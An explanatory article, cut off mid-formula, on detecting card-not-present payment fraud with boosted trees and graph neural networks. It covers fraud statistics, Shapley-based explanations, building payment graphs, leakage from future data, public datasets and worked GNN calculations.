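# Graph Neural Networks for Card-Not-Present Fraud Detection, and Why Their Embeddings Are Hard to Explain

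## Card-not-present fraud and how a payment is scored

Card-not-present (CNP) fraud is the misuse of card details to buy something online, by phone or by mail order, where the seller never handles the card. Banks, card networks and payment companies fight it by giving each payment a risk score while the customer waits. The standard scoring model uses a table with one row per payment and one column per feature, such as the amount or the delivery address. A graph neural network (GNN) uses a graph that connects each payment to its card, and the card to other payments, devices, addresses and merchants. It can detect groups of accounts that commit fraud together, which a single row seldom reveals. Its scores are harder to explain because it encodes these connections as an embedding, a list of unnamed learned numbers used to compute the score. The usual explanation methods then attribute the score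 to those numbers instead of to the amount or the address.

### From checkout to decision

Suppose a customer orders a £900 camera from an online shop and asks for delivery to an address she has never used. The checkout page collects her card number, expiry date and security code, her billing and delivery addresses, her email address, and device data such as the IP address. The shop also has a record of what is in her basket and what she has bought there before, but not of the purchase she made at a different shop four minutes earlier.

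A payment processor, which handles card payments for many merchants, receives the order next and can give it a first score. Stripe's fraud system, Radar, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in less than 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, and then allows the payment, blocks it or sends it for further checks. If the payment goes ahead, the merchant's bank (the acquirer) forwards it to the card network as a short authorisation message with the card number, the amount, the merchant, its line of business and its country. The message normally doesn't include the items ordered. The network can compare it with a record of the same card at every other merchant on its system, which the shop doesn't have.

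Card networks turn that record into scores for the banks that issue the cards. Visa's product page *Go deeper to detect more CNP fraud* advertises a model for CNP payments that analyses over 900 attributes within milliseconds and returns a two-digit risk score. Mastercard's equivalent helps banks score 125 billion transactions a year, and its newer version takes less than 50 milliseconds to assess the relationships between the parties around a payment, according to Electronic Payments International's *Mastercard supercharges consumer protection with gen-AI*. These are the vendors' own figures, but they agree on the order of magnitude of the scoring time. Any model that needs a card's history or its links to other cards has to find them in a few hundredths of a second, which in practice means computing most of them beforehand.

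The issuer, the customer's own bank, makes the final decision. It knows her balance, her spending over the years and any fraud on the account, and it combines the network's score with its own models and rules. It can approve the payment, decline it or ask her to prove who she is. In the European Economic Area (EEA), the law requires this proof by default for online card payments, but not for phone and mail orders. The requirement is called strong customer authentication and typically involves two independent checks, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. A payment provider with low fraud rates may skip these checks for remote payments of up to €500 that its own analysis rates as low risk. This exemption covered about 29% of the remote card payments that went through without authentication in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report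 on Payment Fraud*. A risk score in the EEA therefore often determines whether the customer must authenticate, as well as whether the payment succeeds.

If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the cardholder disputes it and the bank reverses it, which is called a chargeback. Card network rules and national law determine who bears the loss. It is usually the merchant, unless the cardholder was authenticated, in which case it is usually the issuer. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, a survey of debit card issuers with more than $10 billion in assets, fits this pattern, with merchants absorbing 65.1% of CNP fraud losses in 2023. In Europe, the EBA and ECB found that payment users bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, including losses from in-person fraud, but the share varied widely by country. Providers in Ireland covered over 80% of card losses,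 while users in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania often bore more than 70%. A provider that uses an exemption to skip authentication is liable for any unauthorised payment that results, so under the low-risk exemption it loses money when it wrongly scores a fraudulent payment as low-risk.

### How much fraud there is

The most recent of the large counts comes from UK Finance, the British trade body for banks. According to its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), CNP fraud made up 3.20 million of the 3.78 million card fraud cases in 2025, more than in any year before. AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jul 24* covers Australia for the twelve months to June 2025. The table lists these figures alongside the European and American ones.

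| Place and period | CNP fraud | All card fraud | CNP share by value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEA, 2024 | about €1.1bn | €1.3bn | 83% | EBA and ECB |
| UK, 2025 | £423.5m | £594.9m | 71% | UK Finance |
| Australia, year to June 2025 | A$746m | A$854m | 87% | AusPayNet |
| US, large debit card issuers, 2023 | share only | share only | 54% | Federal Reserve |

The rows measure slightly different things. The American one leaves out credit cards and smaller banks, while the European one counts all remote card payments on cards from the EEA. The American share is lower partly because in-person fraud is still more common there. Counterfeit cards caused 17.5% of American losses and less than 1% of British ones. Remote payments still account for a disproportionate share of fraud everywhere. In Europe, they made up 28% of card spending and 83% of card fraud.

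Fraud also concentrates where authentication is weakest. The fraud rate on European cards was 17 times higher for payments to recipients outside the EEA, where strong authentication may not apply, than for domestic payments. Australians lost A$746 million to CNP fraud, A$434 million of it at overseas merchants. The overseas fraud rate was A$10.75 per A$1,000 spent, compared with A$0.75 domestically.

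### Why the learning problem is hard

Fraud costs a large sum of money but makes up a tiny fraction of payments. In the EEA, 0.068% of remote card payments were fraudulent in 2024, about one in 1,500. Across all Australian card transactions, in person and remote, the rate was 0.0356%, or one in 2,800. A training set of a million payments may therefore contain only a few hundred fraudulent ones.

Fraud labels arrive late. A payment is labeled as fraud only after the cardholder notices it, disputes it and gets a chargeback, and card networks generally allow about four months for that. Until then, it is recorded as legitimate. A team that trains its model on last week's payments therefore includes many mislabeled frauds, but waiting for the disputes means training on tactics that are months old. Declined payments cannot produce chargebacks, so the bank may never find out whether the customer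 was genuine. Some chargebacks do not involve theft, because customers sometimes dispute purchases they did make.

Fraud changes in response to defences. The Federal Reserve notes that fraud moved online after chip cards made in-person fraud harder. According to UK Finance, when one-time passcodes made online fraud harder, criminals began tricking customers into reading the codes out, often to load the victim's card into a digital wallet. British CNP losses were nearly the same in 2016 (£432 million) and 2025 (£424 million), but the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million and the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. An amount threshold that caught a good deal of fraud in 2016 would miss much of it now.

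UK Finance also describes a scheme that shows how legitimate a single fraudulent payment can look. A criminal advertises discounted goods on a fake social media profile. When a shopper orders something, the criminal keeps the shopper's money and buys the item from a genuine retailer with someone else's stolen card details. If the parcel goes straight to the shopper, it reaches a real person at a real address, and the retailer sees what looks like a gift order.

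### Why accuracy misleads

Take a million remote payments at the European rate, of which 680 are fraudulent. A "model" that approves everything is right 999,320 times and has an accuracy of 99.932%. Now take a real model that flags 1,000 payments for a block or a further check, with these results:

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 280 | 998,720 |

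This model stops 400 frauds, misses 280 and raises 600 false alarms. Its 880 errors give it an accuracy of 99.912%, which is lower than the accuracy of approving every payment, 99.932%.

Precision and recall avoid the trap because neither counts the many legitimate payments that were not flagged. Precision is the fraction of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 400 / 1,000 = 40%. Recall is the fraction of fraudulent payments that the model flags, here 400 / 680 = 59%. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the right balance depends on what a missed fraud costs compared with an angry customer and a lost sale.

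The same arithmetic puts vendors' error rates in perspective. Stripe reports that Radar incorrectly blocks just 0.1% of legitimate payments. If the million payments above ran through a system with that error rate, it would block about 1,000 good customers, more than the total number of frauds. Even if it caught every fraud, its precision would be about 40%. (Stripe's merchants may well face a different fraud rate from the European average, which would move the figure.)

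Average precision sums up a model's performance over all thresholds. Sort the payments from the highest score to the lowest and go down the list, recording precision and recall at each step k. Then

AP = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

where Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall among the top k payments. Recall rises only when the next payment on the list is a fraud, so the formula amounts to the mean of the precision at each fraud's position. If there are three frauds and they stand first, third and sixth, the precisions at those points are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average precision is 0.72. A perfect ranking earns 1. A random one earns roughly the fraud rate itself, which is 0.00068 in the European example, so a score of 0.4 can be an excellent result. This dependence on the fraud rate also means that nobody can compare average precision across datasets at face value, and the public datasets that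 researchers use often contain a good deal more fraud than real traffic.

### Boosted trees on a table of features

The standard model is a set of boosted decision trees, often built with XGBoost or LightGBM. It is trained on a table in which each row is a past payment. Some columns come straight from the payment, such as the amount, the merchant's line of business, and the country. Analysts compute others from history, such as the time since the card's last purchase, the number of payments it made in the past hour, or whether the delivery address is new.

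A decision tree is a sequence of tests on those columns. The first might separate payments with a new delivery address from the rest, the second might separate amounts above £500, the third gaps of under ten minutes since the last purchase. Each path ends in a leaf, and each leaf holds a number that goes into the score. One tree of this kind is a crude model. Boosting adds up several hundred of them:

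F(x) = F₀ + η h₁(x) + η h₂(x) + … + η h_M(x)

Here x is the payment's row, each h is a tree, and η is a small step size, often below 0.1. F(x) is in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of fraud divided by the chance of no fraud. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F(x))) turns F(x) into a probability.

Training begins with the constant F₀, the log-odds of the overall fraud rate, about −7.3 in the European example. For every training payment, the algorithm then subtracts the current fraud probability from the label (1 for fraud, 0 for legitimate). At a current probability of 0.02, this gap is 0.98 for a fraud and −0.02 for a legitimate payment. The next tree groups payments with similar gaps into the same leaf, and its leaf values move the scores toward the correct labels. Over many rounds, the new trees concentrate on the payments that earlier trees got wrong.

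Tree models suit payment data well. Their splits do not depend on a column's units, so amounts in pounds and times in minutes need no rescaling. The common implementations handle missing values directly, and one tree can express a combination, such as a large amount and a new address, that a simple weighted sum would miss. Scoring a row takes far less time than the few dozen milliseconds available.

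Teams often discard most of the legitimate payments before training to make fraud less rare in the data. If they keep one in fifty, they inflate the odds of fraud fiftyfold and must subtract ln 50, about 3.9, from each log-odds score to recover realistic probabilities. They should also test the model on payments later than those in the training set, with a gap long enough for the chargebacks to arrive. A random split would let the model learn from fraud tactics that appeared after some of the test payments, which would overstate its performance.

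The table's main limitation is that its rows are not linked to each other. When forty cards have used the same phone in two days, a boosted tree can use that fact only if someone anticipated the pattern and built a column for it.

### Explaining a score feature by feature

When a bank blocks the payment for the £900 camera, an analyst will want to know why. A feature attribution explains the score by splitting it into one contribution per feature. The most common way to compute these contributions comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and here the features are the members and the score is the winnings.

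Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the subset S keep this payment's values and the others take values from a set of reference payments. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins the subset S. The first is a weight, the fraction of all possible orders of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is thus the average change that the feature makes over every order in which one could add the features. One consequence makes it popular with analysts: the contributions add up exactly to the score,

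F(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

where φ₀ = v(∅) is the average output over the reference payments.

Take a toy model with three features, the amount (£900), the new delivery address, and the four minutes since the last purchase. Suppose it gives these average outputs in log-odds:

| Features that keep this payment's values | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | −7.0 |
| amount | −6.3 |
| new address | −5.8 |
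| time since last purchase | −6.4 |
| amount and address | −4.1 |
| amount and time | −5.7 |
| address and time | −5.2 |
| all three | −2.0 |

Three features can be added in six orders. The amount comes first in two of them and raises the output by 0.7 each time. It comes second in two more, adding 1.7 after the new address and 0.7 after the short gap. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 3.2 each time. The average over the six orders is 1.7. The same calculation gives 2.2 for the new address and 1.1 for the short gap. The three averages account for the whole change in the output, since −7.0 + 1.7 + 2.2 + 1.1 = −2.0.

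The model gives the payment about a 12% probability of fraud, compared with 0.09% for the baseline. The new address multiplies the odds of fraud by about nine, the amount by about five and a half, and the short gap by three. With this breakdown, an analyst can call the customer and ask about the specific details, such as whether they ordered a camera to a new address. If the bank declined the payment by mistake, the analyst can tell the customer which factors raised the score.

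On its own, the £900 amount adds only 0.7. Most of its 1.7 contribution comes from its combination with the other two features, because the Shapley formula divides such joint effects among the features involved. The contributions also depend on the reference payments. If the bank compared the camera with other purchases from electronics shops, where £900 is ordinary, the amount would probably count for less. The attribution explains the model's output and does not show whether a crime took place, so a customer who has just moved house and a thief with her card number would get the same explanation for the same payment.

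With three features the table has eight rows. With thirty it would have over a billion, and real models use hundreds of features. TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree models, avoids computing every row. For a given subset S, it sends the payment down each tree. At a split on a feature in S, it follows the payment's own branch. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights them by the fraction of training payments that took each one. It does this for all subsets in a single pass through each tree, so its running time grows with the size of the trees, not the number of subsets. The score is the sum of the trees' outputs, so a feature's contributions from each tree can be added together. The result is exact for this way of filling in the absent features, and the algorithm is fast enough to run on every payment a bank flags.

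All of this depends on the columns having names. An embedding is a list of learned numbers that represents an object, such as a card, a merchant or a payment. Objects that behave alike in the training data tend to get similar lists. Each position in the list is an embedding dimension, and training sets its value without giving it a meaning that a person could look up. A bank can add 64 of these dimensions to the table beside the amount and the address, and TreeSHAP will divide the score among all the columns as before. The analyst may then learn that dimension 17 added 2.2 to the log-odds, which doesn't help her decide what to ask the customer.

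## Building a graph from payment records

Payment companies keep their records in tables, so before they can use a graph neural network, someone has to decide which things in the tables become points (nodes) and which pairs of nodes get a link. These decisions limit both what the model can learn and what anyone can explain afterwards. For example, an analyst cannot trace a score back to a shared phone if the graph does not include phones.

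### Two orders to one address

Suppose someone orders a £650 phone to the same delivery address the day after the £900 camera order. The two orders use different cards, email addresses and customer accounts. In a table, they are two rows that match in only one of hundreds of columns.

One way to build the graph is to give shared entities, such as addresses, their own nodes. *xFraud* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built on eBay's payment data with five kinds of node: payments, payment tokens (codes that stand in for card numbers), email addresses, shipping addresses and buyers. Each payment is linked to every entity it uses. The two orders become two payments, two tokens, two email addresses, two buyers and one shipping address, which makes nine nodes and eight links. The camera and phone payments are two steps apart, connected through the shipping address. Only the payment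 nodes carry data, up to 480 features from eBay's risk system. The address node starts out blank and gets its content from the payments around it.

The other common design leaves out the entities and directly links payments that have something in common. The camera and phone orders are then two nodes with one link. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) builds a graph of this kind from IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online payments. It links two payments if they share a value in a card field or have the same billing region and product code, a combination it uses as a stand-in for the merchant. It does not link payments by delivery address, so our two orders would be linked only if their billing regions and product codes matched.

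If k payments share an address, the entity design needs k links and the direct design needs k(k − 1)/2. For a thousand payments, that is 1,000 links versus 499,500. Builders of direct graphs therefore cap the number of links per payment, and their choice of cap changes the graph a great deal. Uddin and Aziz report 385,018 links among 590,540 payments. Uddin (2026), in *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, rebuilt the graph from the same records by linking each payment to the ten most recent earlier payments on the same card and the five most recent with the same region and product. That graph has 7,885,609 links, about twenty times as many. Uddin acknowledges that region plus product does not identify a merchant.

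A direct link between two payments also doesn't show why they are connected unless the builder labels it, for example as "same card" or "same address". In *FinFraudBench*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) distinguish graphs with one type of node and link, graphs with one type of node and several labelled types of link, and graphs with several types of both. They argue that only the last kind, called a heterogeneous graph, keeps the full structure of the original records. It is also the easiest to explain, since the address is itself a node that the analyst can point to.

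Some graphs have no payment nodes. *Behavior-Grounded Semantic Enrichment for Financial Fraud Modeling and Reasoning* (2026) uses users and merchants as nodes and scores the users. This works better for finding criminal accounts than for detecting card-not-present fraud, where the account often belongs to the victim. Rao and colleagues favour scoring payments because an honest buyer's record can contain fraudulent payments once a thief has the card details.

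### Choosing the identifiers

Rao and colleagues kept the types of entity around which fraud tends to cluster. In *BRIGHT*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2022) describe a later eBay system that also has nodes for IP addresses, devices and phone numbers. Each added type creates more paths between payments, and some paths are more informative than others. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (2025) separates "hard" links, such as a shared card, phone number or national ID, from weaker "soft" ones. Hard links are precise, but many fraud rings avoid reusing those identifiers. The method therefore merges accounts joined by hard links into single nodes, then connects the merged nodes through soft links. This doubled coverage compared with hard links alone, while precision stayed high.

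Very common entities cause the opposite problem. If a supermarket chain is a node, all its customers' payments are two steps apart, and a model that combines information from neighbours will mix data from thousands of unrelated customers. *Intelligent Anti-Money Laundering Solution Based upon Novel Community Detection* (2025), which deals with bank transfers, treats particularly large and complex connected groups as unlikely to be gangs, because they may have formed around big merchants. Hari, Sahayam and Srinivasavarma (2026), in *RGH-GNN*, link accounts that share an email domain but exclude the common email providers. They also link accounts with the same card type, which seems to reintroduce the kind of noise that the email rule removes. *Behavior-Grounded Semantic Enrichment* links merchants that have users in common, gives less weight to widely shared connections, and keeps a link only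 if each merchant is among the other's strongest matches.

Deleting every busy node would be a mistake, though. Parcel-forwarding warehouses receive goods for many unrelated honest customers, but fraudsters use them too. Rao and colleagues examined a warehouse address that connected fraudulent and apparently legitimate payments by many buyers with many cards. eBay's investigators thought that some of the "legitimate" payments might be frauds whose chargebacks had not arrived or had never reached eBay. Criminals might also have made a few honest purchases to build trust in their accounts. Under either explanation, the shared address was the clue to the fraud. xFraud keeps such nodes and limits their influence by sampling at most 32 neighbours per step in its two smaller graphs and 512 in the largest.

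Most entities have the opposite problem of too few links. The three eBay graphs have 2.1, 1.5 and 3.4 links per node, compared with 11.2 in a widely used graph of academic papers. In the sparsest, which has 3.75 million payments and 5.1 million entities, the average entity is linked to only 2.6 payments. Live traffic is probably sparser still, because the researchers dropped neighbourhoods with fewer than five payments when they built the datasets. A new customer with a new card and a new address gives the model no neighbours to learn from, so the graph adds nothing to the data already in the table.

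A guest checkout has no buyer account, so a graph that connects payments only through accounts would leave the order isolated. xFraud still links the order to its payment token, email address and delivery address, any of which may appear in earlier orders. Rao and colleagues also describe a guest order for which this design fails, with a newly registered email address, a café's internet connection, a card new to eBay, and delivery to a public warehouse.

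### Links to the future

Suppose a fraud ring uses one phone to place forty orders with forty stolen cards over two days. At the first order, the phone is linked to only one card, and the count reaches forty only at the last. If a researcher builds the graph from the complete dataset, every order is linked to a phone with forty cards, which is a strong sign of fraud. The model then catches the first order as easily as the last, which it could not do at a real checkout.

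The same leak occurs when a neural network collects information from neighbouring nodes, since a payment's neighbours in a finished graph include later payments. Lu and colleagues found it in eBay's earlier prototypes, where features of future events were used to score past ones. They also note that the xFraud paper, which several of them co-wrote, did not discuss time. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) discloses a similar choice. It uses the whole network of transfers to count how often each account appears and how many distinct senders pay into it, before splitting the transfers at random into training and test sets. The paper accordingly presents its results as valid when the complete network is available, which is never the case for a bank that scores payments as they happen.

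The basic remedy is to compute everything about a payment from a graph that stops at the time of the payment. Khaleghpour and McKinney (2026), in *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*, write this for Bitcoin transactions as

G≤t = (V≤t, E≤t)

where V≤t holds the nodes and E≤t the links observed up to time step t. Features for transactions at step t come from G≤t alone. For the ring above, this gives the first order a phone with one card, the second a phone with two, and so on.

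BRIGHT applies the idea at a larger scale. It makes a separate copy of each entity for each day on which a payment uses it, so a phone used on five days becomes five nodes. Earlier payments and entities exchange information in both directions, but the link from an entity to the payment being scored runs one way, so information from that payment cannot reach another payment's score through a shared phone. The copies increased the training graph from 153.9 million links to 332.0 million. BRIGHT also recomputes its entity embeddings only once a day, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge is too slow where the data must be fresher. A ring that uses forty cards in an afternoon, for example, could finish before the phone's embedding changes.

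Even when the links are correct, a careless training procedure can leak test data into the model. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) identifies two common leaks in work on Elliptic, a public graph of Bitcoin transactions. Researchers often train on a graph that already contains the test transactions, or run the network over the full graph and ignore only the test labels. In both cases, features from the test period influence training. The paper's own protocol trains only on nodes and links from the training period, but it standardises the features with averages taken over all the labelled data, for consistency with earlier work. The paper acknowledges that this could in principle leak a little information from the test period.

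Uddin proposes a simple check for features that use later data, which involves cutting the data at the end of the training period, recomputing every feature, and comparing the values with those from the full dataset. If a feature changes for a payment before the cut, it must have used later rows. In an earlier version of the study, the card counts failed this check on every row. Uddin and Aziz had split the payments at random in that version, and their graph network had the highest average precision of all the models on the test set, 0.633. In the rebuilt study, where the test payments come after the training ones, the graph network did not outperform the same network without its links. Other parts of the set-up also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the leak's effect.

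### What the public datasets contain

Banks rarely publish payment records, so most academic work uses a handful of public tables. They differ greatly in what a graph can represent.

| Dataset | What it records | Payments | Fraud share | Identifiers for nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | real online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | card fields, billing region, email domain, some device data |
| ULB | real European card payments, 2013 | 284,807 | 0.17% | none |
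| PaySim | simulated mobile money | about 6.4 million | 0.13% | sending and receiving accounts |
| TabFormer | simulated card payments | about 24 million | 0.12% | customer, card, merchant |
| Sparkov | simulated card payments | about 1.85 million | 0.52% | customer, card, merchant |

The IEEE-CIS dataset is the closest to the subject, since all its payments are card-not-present. The payment company Vesta supplied it for a 2019 competition. Its fraud share is about fifty times the European rate for remote payments. It has no account identifier, so Uddin combines six card fields into a makeshift card key, which yields 12,687 keys for the 354,324 payments in the training period. That averages 28 payments per key in about a hundred days, so many keys probably cover several customers. Of the test payments, 97.9% have a key that occurs in training, so the test measures performance on familiar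 cards. Device data exists for at most a quarter of the payments and typically names a phone model or operating system that thousands of people use.

In IEEE-CIS, Vesta labelled a payment as fraud if the cardholder disputed it, and also labelled later payments as fraud if they shared its account, email address or billing address. A graph model that connects payments through cards and billing regions may therefore score well partly because it learns this labelling rule.

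Column names also limit explanation. Hari and colleagues count 17 named and 376 anonymous columns in the main table. Vesta disclosed the broad purpose of some groups, such as counts and time gaps, but not the exact meanings. Even a method that traces a score from the embedding back to the original columns may therefore end at one called V258, which helps an analyst no more than "dimension 17" did.

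Simulated datasets have clear names and complete identifiers, but their fraud follows whatever rules the programmer wrote. A graph model can find a fraud ring in them only if the simulator creates rings. PaySim simulates transfers between mobile money accounts, without cards or checkouts, so a good result on it is weak evidence about card-not-present fraud. IBM's TabFormer marks which payments took place online, but neither it nor Sparkov includes email addresses, devices or delivery addresses. When Chen and colleagues turned the Sparkov table into a graph, more than 1.8 million payments shared only about 2,760 customers, cards, merchants, categories and locations. The average entity in that graph is linked to over 3,300 payments, compared with 2.6 in the sparsest eBay graph, so a method tuned on one can easily fail on the other.

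The ULB data, named after the Université Libre de Bruxelles, has no column identifying a card, customer or merchant that could link payments. To protect privacy, its publishers replaced the original columns, except time and amount, with 28 principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the originals. Papers still build graphs from it. *An Attention-Driven Heterogeneous GNN Model for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Jayabalan and Radhakrishnan, 2026) connects payments that are close in time, through nodes for one-hour windows and other links, and payments of similar size, through nodes for ten ranges of amount. The data covers two days, so an average hour node links almost 6,000 payments whose only known connection is that they happened in the same hour. The paper reports 99.15% precision, 98.97% recall and an F1 score of 99.48%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and cannot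 exceed the larger of the two, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

*TMR-GGNN* (Tewari, Shilpi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and creates the missing entities. It groups payments by similarity on the first ten components and calls each group a customer, does the same with the next ten for merchants, and derives "devices" from a summary of all 28 components plus the time and the amount. Linking similar payments may still help a classifier, much as comparing a payment with the nearest known cases would. But each payment's "customer" is determined entirely by the numbers in its own row, so the graph cannot show that two payments came from the same person or phone.

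## How a graph neural network turns linked payments into a score

Once the payment records form a graph, a GNN computes an embedding for each node by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours, a step called message passing. A classifier then turns each payment's embedding into a fraud probability. The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition, and a reader can follow it by hand on a graph of three payments.

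### One layer, step by step

Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, introduced GraphSAGE, a popular GNN. For a node v, one layer computes

h′ᵥ = σ( W_own hᵥ + W_nb mᵥ )

Here hᵥ is the node's current list of numbers, initially its raw features, and mᵥ is the mean of its neighbours' lists. Training sets the entries of the matrices W_own and W_nb, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Hamilton and colleagues join hᵥ and mᵥ end to end and multiply the result by one wide matrix, which is equivalent. The survey *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020) writes the two matrices separately, which makes it easier to see what the node and its neighbours each contribute.

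GraphSAGE uses the same matrices at every node, so it can compute an embedding for a payment that did not exist during training, as long as the payment has features. Banks need this because the payments they score are always new.

Take a payment T, an order of roughly average size to an address the customer has used before. Two earlier payments, A and B, came from the same device as T, and both were large orders to new addresses. Each payment has two features: the standardised amount (how many standard deviations it lies above the average) and a flag that equals 1 if the delivery address is new.

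| | Standardised amount | New-address flag |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.2 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of A and B | 1.5 | 1 |

Let the matrix for T's own features have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the matrix for the neighbour mean the rows (1, 2) and (1, −1). Leave out σ for now. Then

own part = (1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0, 1 × 0.2 − 1 × 0) = (0.2, 0.2)

neighbour part = (1 × 1.5 + 2 × 1, 1 × 1.5 − 1 × 1) = (3.5, 0.5)

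embedding of T = (0.2 + 3.5, 0.2 + 0.5) = (3.7, 0.7)

Suppose the classifier computes the log-odds of fraud as dimension 1 minus dimension 2 minus 2. For T this is 3.7 − 0.7 − 2 = 1.0, a fraud probability of 0.73. Without neighbours, T's embedding would be (0.2, 0.2), which gives log-odds of −2 and a probability of 0.12. The two earlier payments therefore multiply T's odds of fraud by e³, or about 20. Each dimension of the embedding combines amounts and address flags from both T and its neighbours.

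The usual choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It would change nothing for T, because both dimensions are positive, but it matters for other payments. An order half a standard deviation below the average, to a new address and with no neighbours, has the embedding (0.5, −1.5). Without ReLU its log-odds are 0 and its probability is 0.50. With ReLU the embedding becomes (0.5, 0), the log-odds −1.5 and the probability 0.18. The non-linearity lets a network represent combinations of features that a weighted sum cannot. (GraphSAGE also rescales every embedding to length 1, which the example omits.)

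A mean has a serious weakness for fraud detection because it does not record how many neighbours there are. Forty payments like A and B would give T the same embedding as two, although forty cards on one phone are far stronger evidence of fraud. Builders can fix this by adding the number of links to each node's features, as Hamilton and colleagues did when they classified academic papers. They also tried other ways of combining neighbours. One of these, which passes each neighbour through a small network and takes the largest value in each position, did slightly better than the mean on most of their tests, but it doesn't count neighbours either.

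### How training sets the matrices

Training starts from random matrices, scores payments with known labels and adjusts every entry to reduce the error. If T turns out to be fraudulent, its label is 1 and its probability of 0.73 leaves a gap of 0.27. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each entry in proportion to this gap and to the number the entry multiplies. With a step size of 0.1, the first row of the neighbour matrix moves from (1, 2) to about (1.04, 2.03) and the second from (1, −1) to about (0.96, −1.03). A device with the same history then raises the score slightly more. Training repeats these steps over many payments until the error stops falling.

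If the chargeback for T arrives after the bank trains the network, T's label during training is 0 and the gap is −0.73. The training step then goes in the wrong direction and is nearly three times as large as it would be with the correct label. It also changes the matrices that the network applies to every other payment.

### What a second layer adds

A second layer repeats the update on the embeddings from the first layer, using new matrices. Suppose B shares a card with a fourth payment, D, which has nothing in common with T. The first layer puts D's features into B's embedding, and the second puts B's embedding into T's, so T's score depends on a payment two steps away. An analyst can write a feature for one step, such as the number of cards used on a device. According to Lu and colleagues, experts at eBay could not do this efficiently for longer paths, because the number of possible features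 grows too fast.

If the graph has entity nodes, information takes two layers to get from A to T, one from A to the device and one from the device to T. In the xFraud system that Rao and colleagues built at eBay, the entity nodes start blank, so a single layer would show only which kinds of entity a payment uses. The entity design also sends T's own features to the device and back, unless the builder makes the link between them run only from the device to T. Without that one-way link, the device in the example would average T, A and B and hold (1.07, 0.67) instead of (1.5, 1).

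Each layer also multiplies the number of nodes the network has to fetch. Hamilton and colleagues limit this by randomly sampling 25 neighbours at the first step and 10 at the second, so each node has at most 250 sampled nodes two steps away. They tested GraphSAGE on academic papers, Reddit posts and proteins. Two layers improved accuracy by 10–15% on average over one, while further layers added 0–5% and made the network 10 to 100 times slower. Nodes in those graphs have between 9 and 492 links on average, compared with about five in BRIGHT's training graph at eBay (153.9 million links, each joining two of the 56.7 million nodes), so a second layer may improve accuracy less on payment data. Hamilton and colleagues also prove that four layers with suitable matrices can approximate how densely a node's neighbours connect to each other, provided that every node has distinct features. A fraud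 ring would stand out on this measure, but the proof does not guarantee that training will find those matrices.

Adding layers can also cause over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging makes the embeddings of fraudulent and legitimate payments in the same part of the graph nearly identical. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transaction Fraud Detection via an Adaptive Graph Neural Network*, argue that criminals make this worse by imitating cardholders, since their payments then have many links to legitimate ones. When the researchers plotted GraphSAGE embeddings of transactions from a financial dataset, the two classes still overlapped after training. Their method therefore ranks neighbours by the similarity of their features and the strength of their links, and keeps only the top few instead of sampling at random. It then gives fraudulent payments some extra neighbours that behave similarly.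 This last step requires knowing which payments are fraudulent, so a bank can use it only in training, not at the checkout.

### Giving neighbours different weights

An ordinary payment can dilute the evidence from suspicious ones. If a third payment, C, came from T's device, for a slightly below-average amount (−0.3) and to a known address, the neighbour mean would fall from (1.5, 1) to (0.9, 0.67), T's log-odds from 1.0 to 0, and its fraud probability from 0.73 to 0.50. A criminal could exploit this by making a few small, normal-looking purchases first.

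Attention replaces the equal weights with learned ones. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, first compute a score for each neighbour j of a node i:

e_ij = LeakyReLU( a · [W hᵢ ‖ W hⱼ] )

Here W is a learned matrix, ‖ joins two lists end to end, a is a learned list of numbers, and LeakyReLU is a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them. The network then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

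α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σₖ exp(e_ik)

The sum runs over all of i's neighbours. If A and B had scores of 1.5 and C a score of 0, their weights would be 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Using these weights instead of the plain mean, with all else unchanged, would give T log-odds of 0.7 and a probability of 0.67. C would still lower T's probability, but by much less. In practice, the network computes several sets of weights in parallel and joins the results, which makes training more stable.

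Attention is not always worth the added complexity. Lu and colleagues trained their eBay network once with attention, for an average precision of 0.439, and once with fixed weights, for 0.442.

### Separate matrices for cards, devices and addresses

The example treats every link alike, so a shared billing region would raise T's score as much as a shared phone. Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, give each type of link its own matrix:

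h′ᵢ = σ( W₀ hᵢ + Σᵣ Wᵣ mᵢᵣ )

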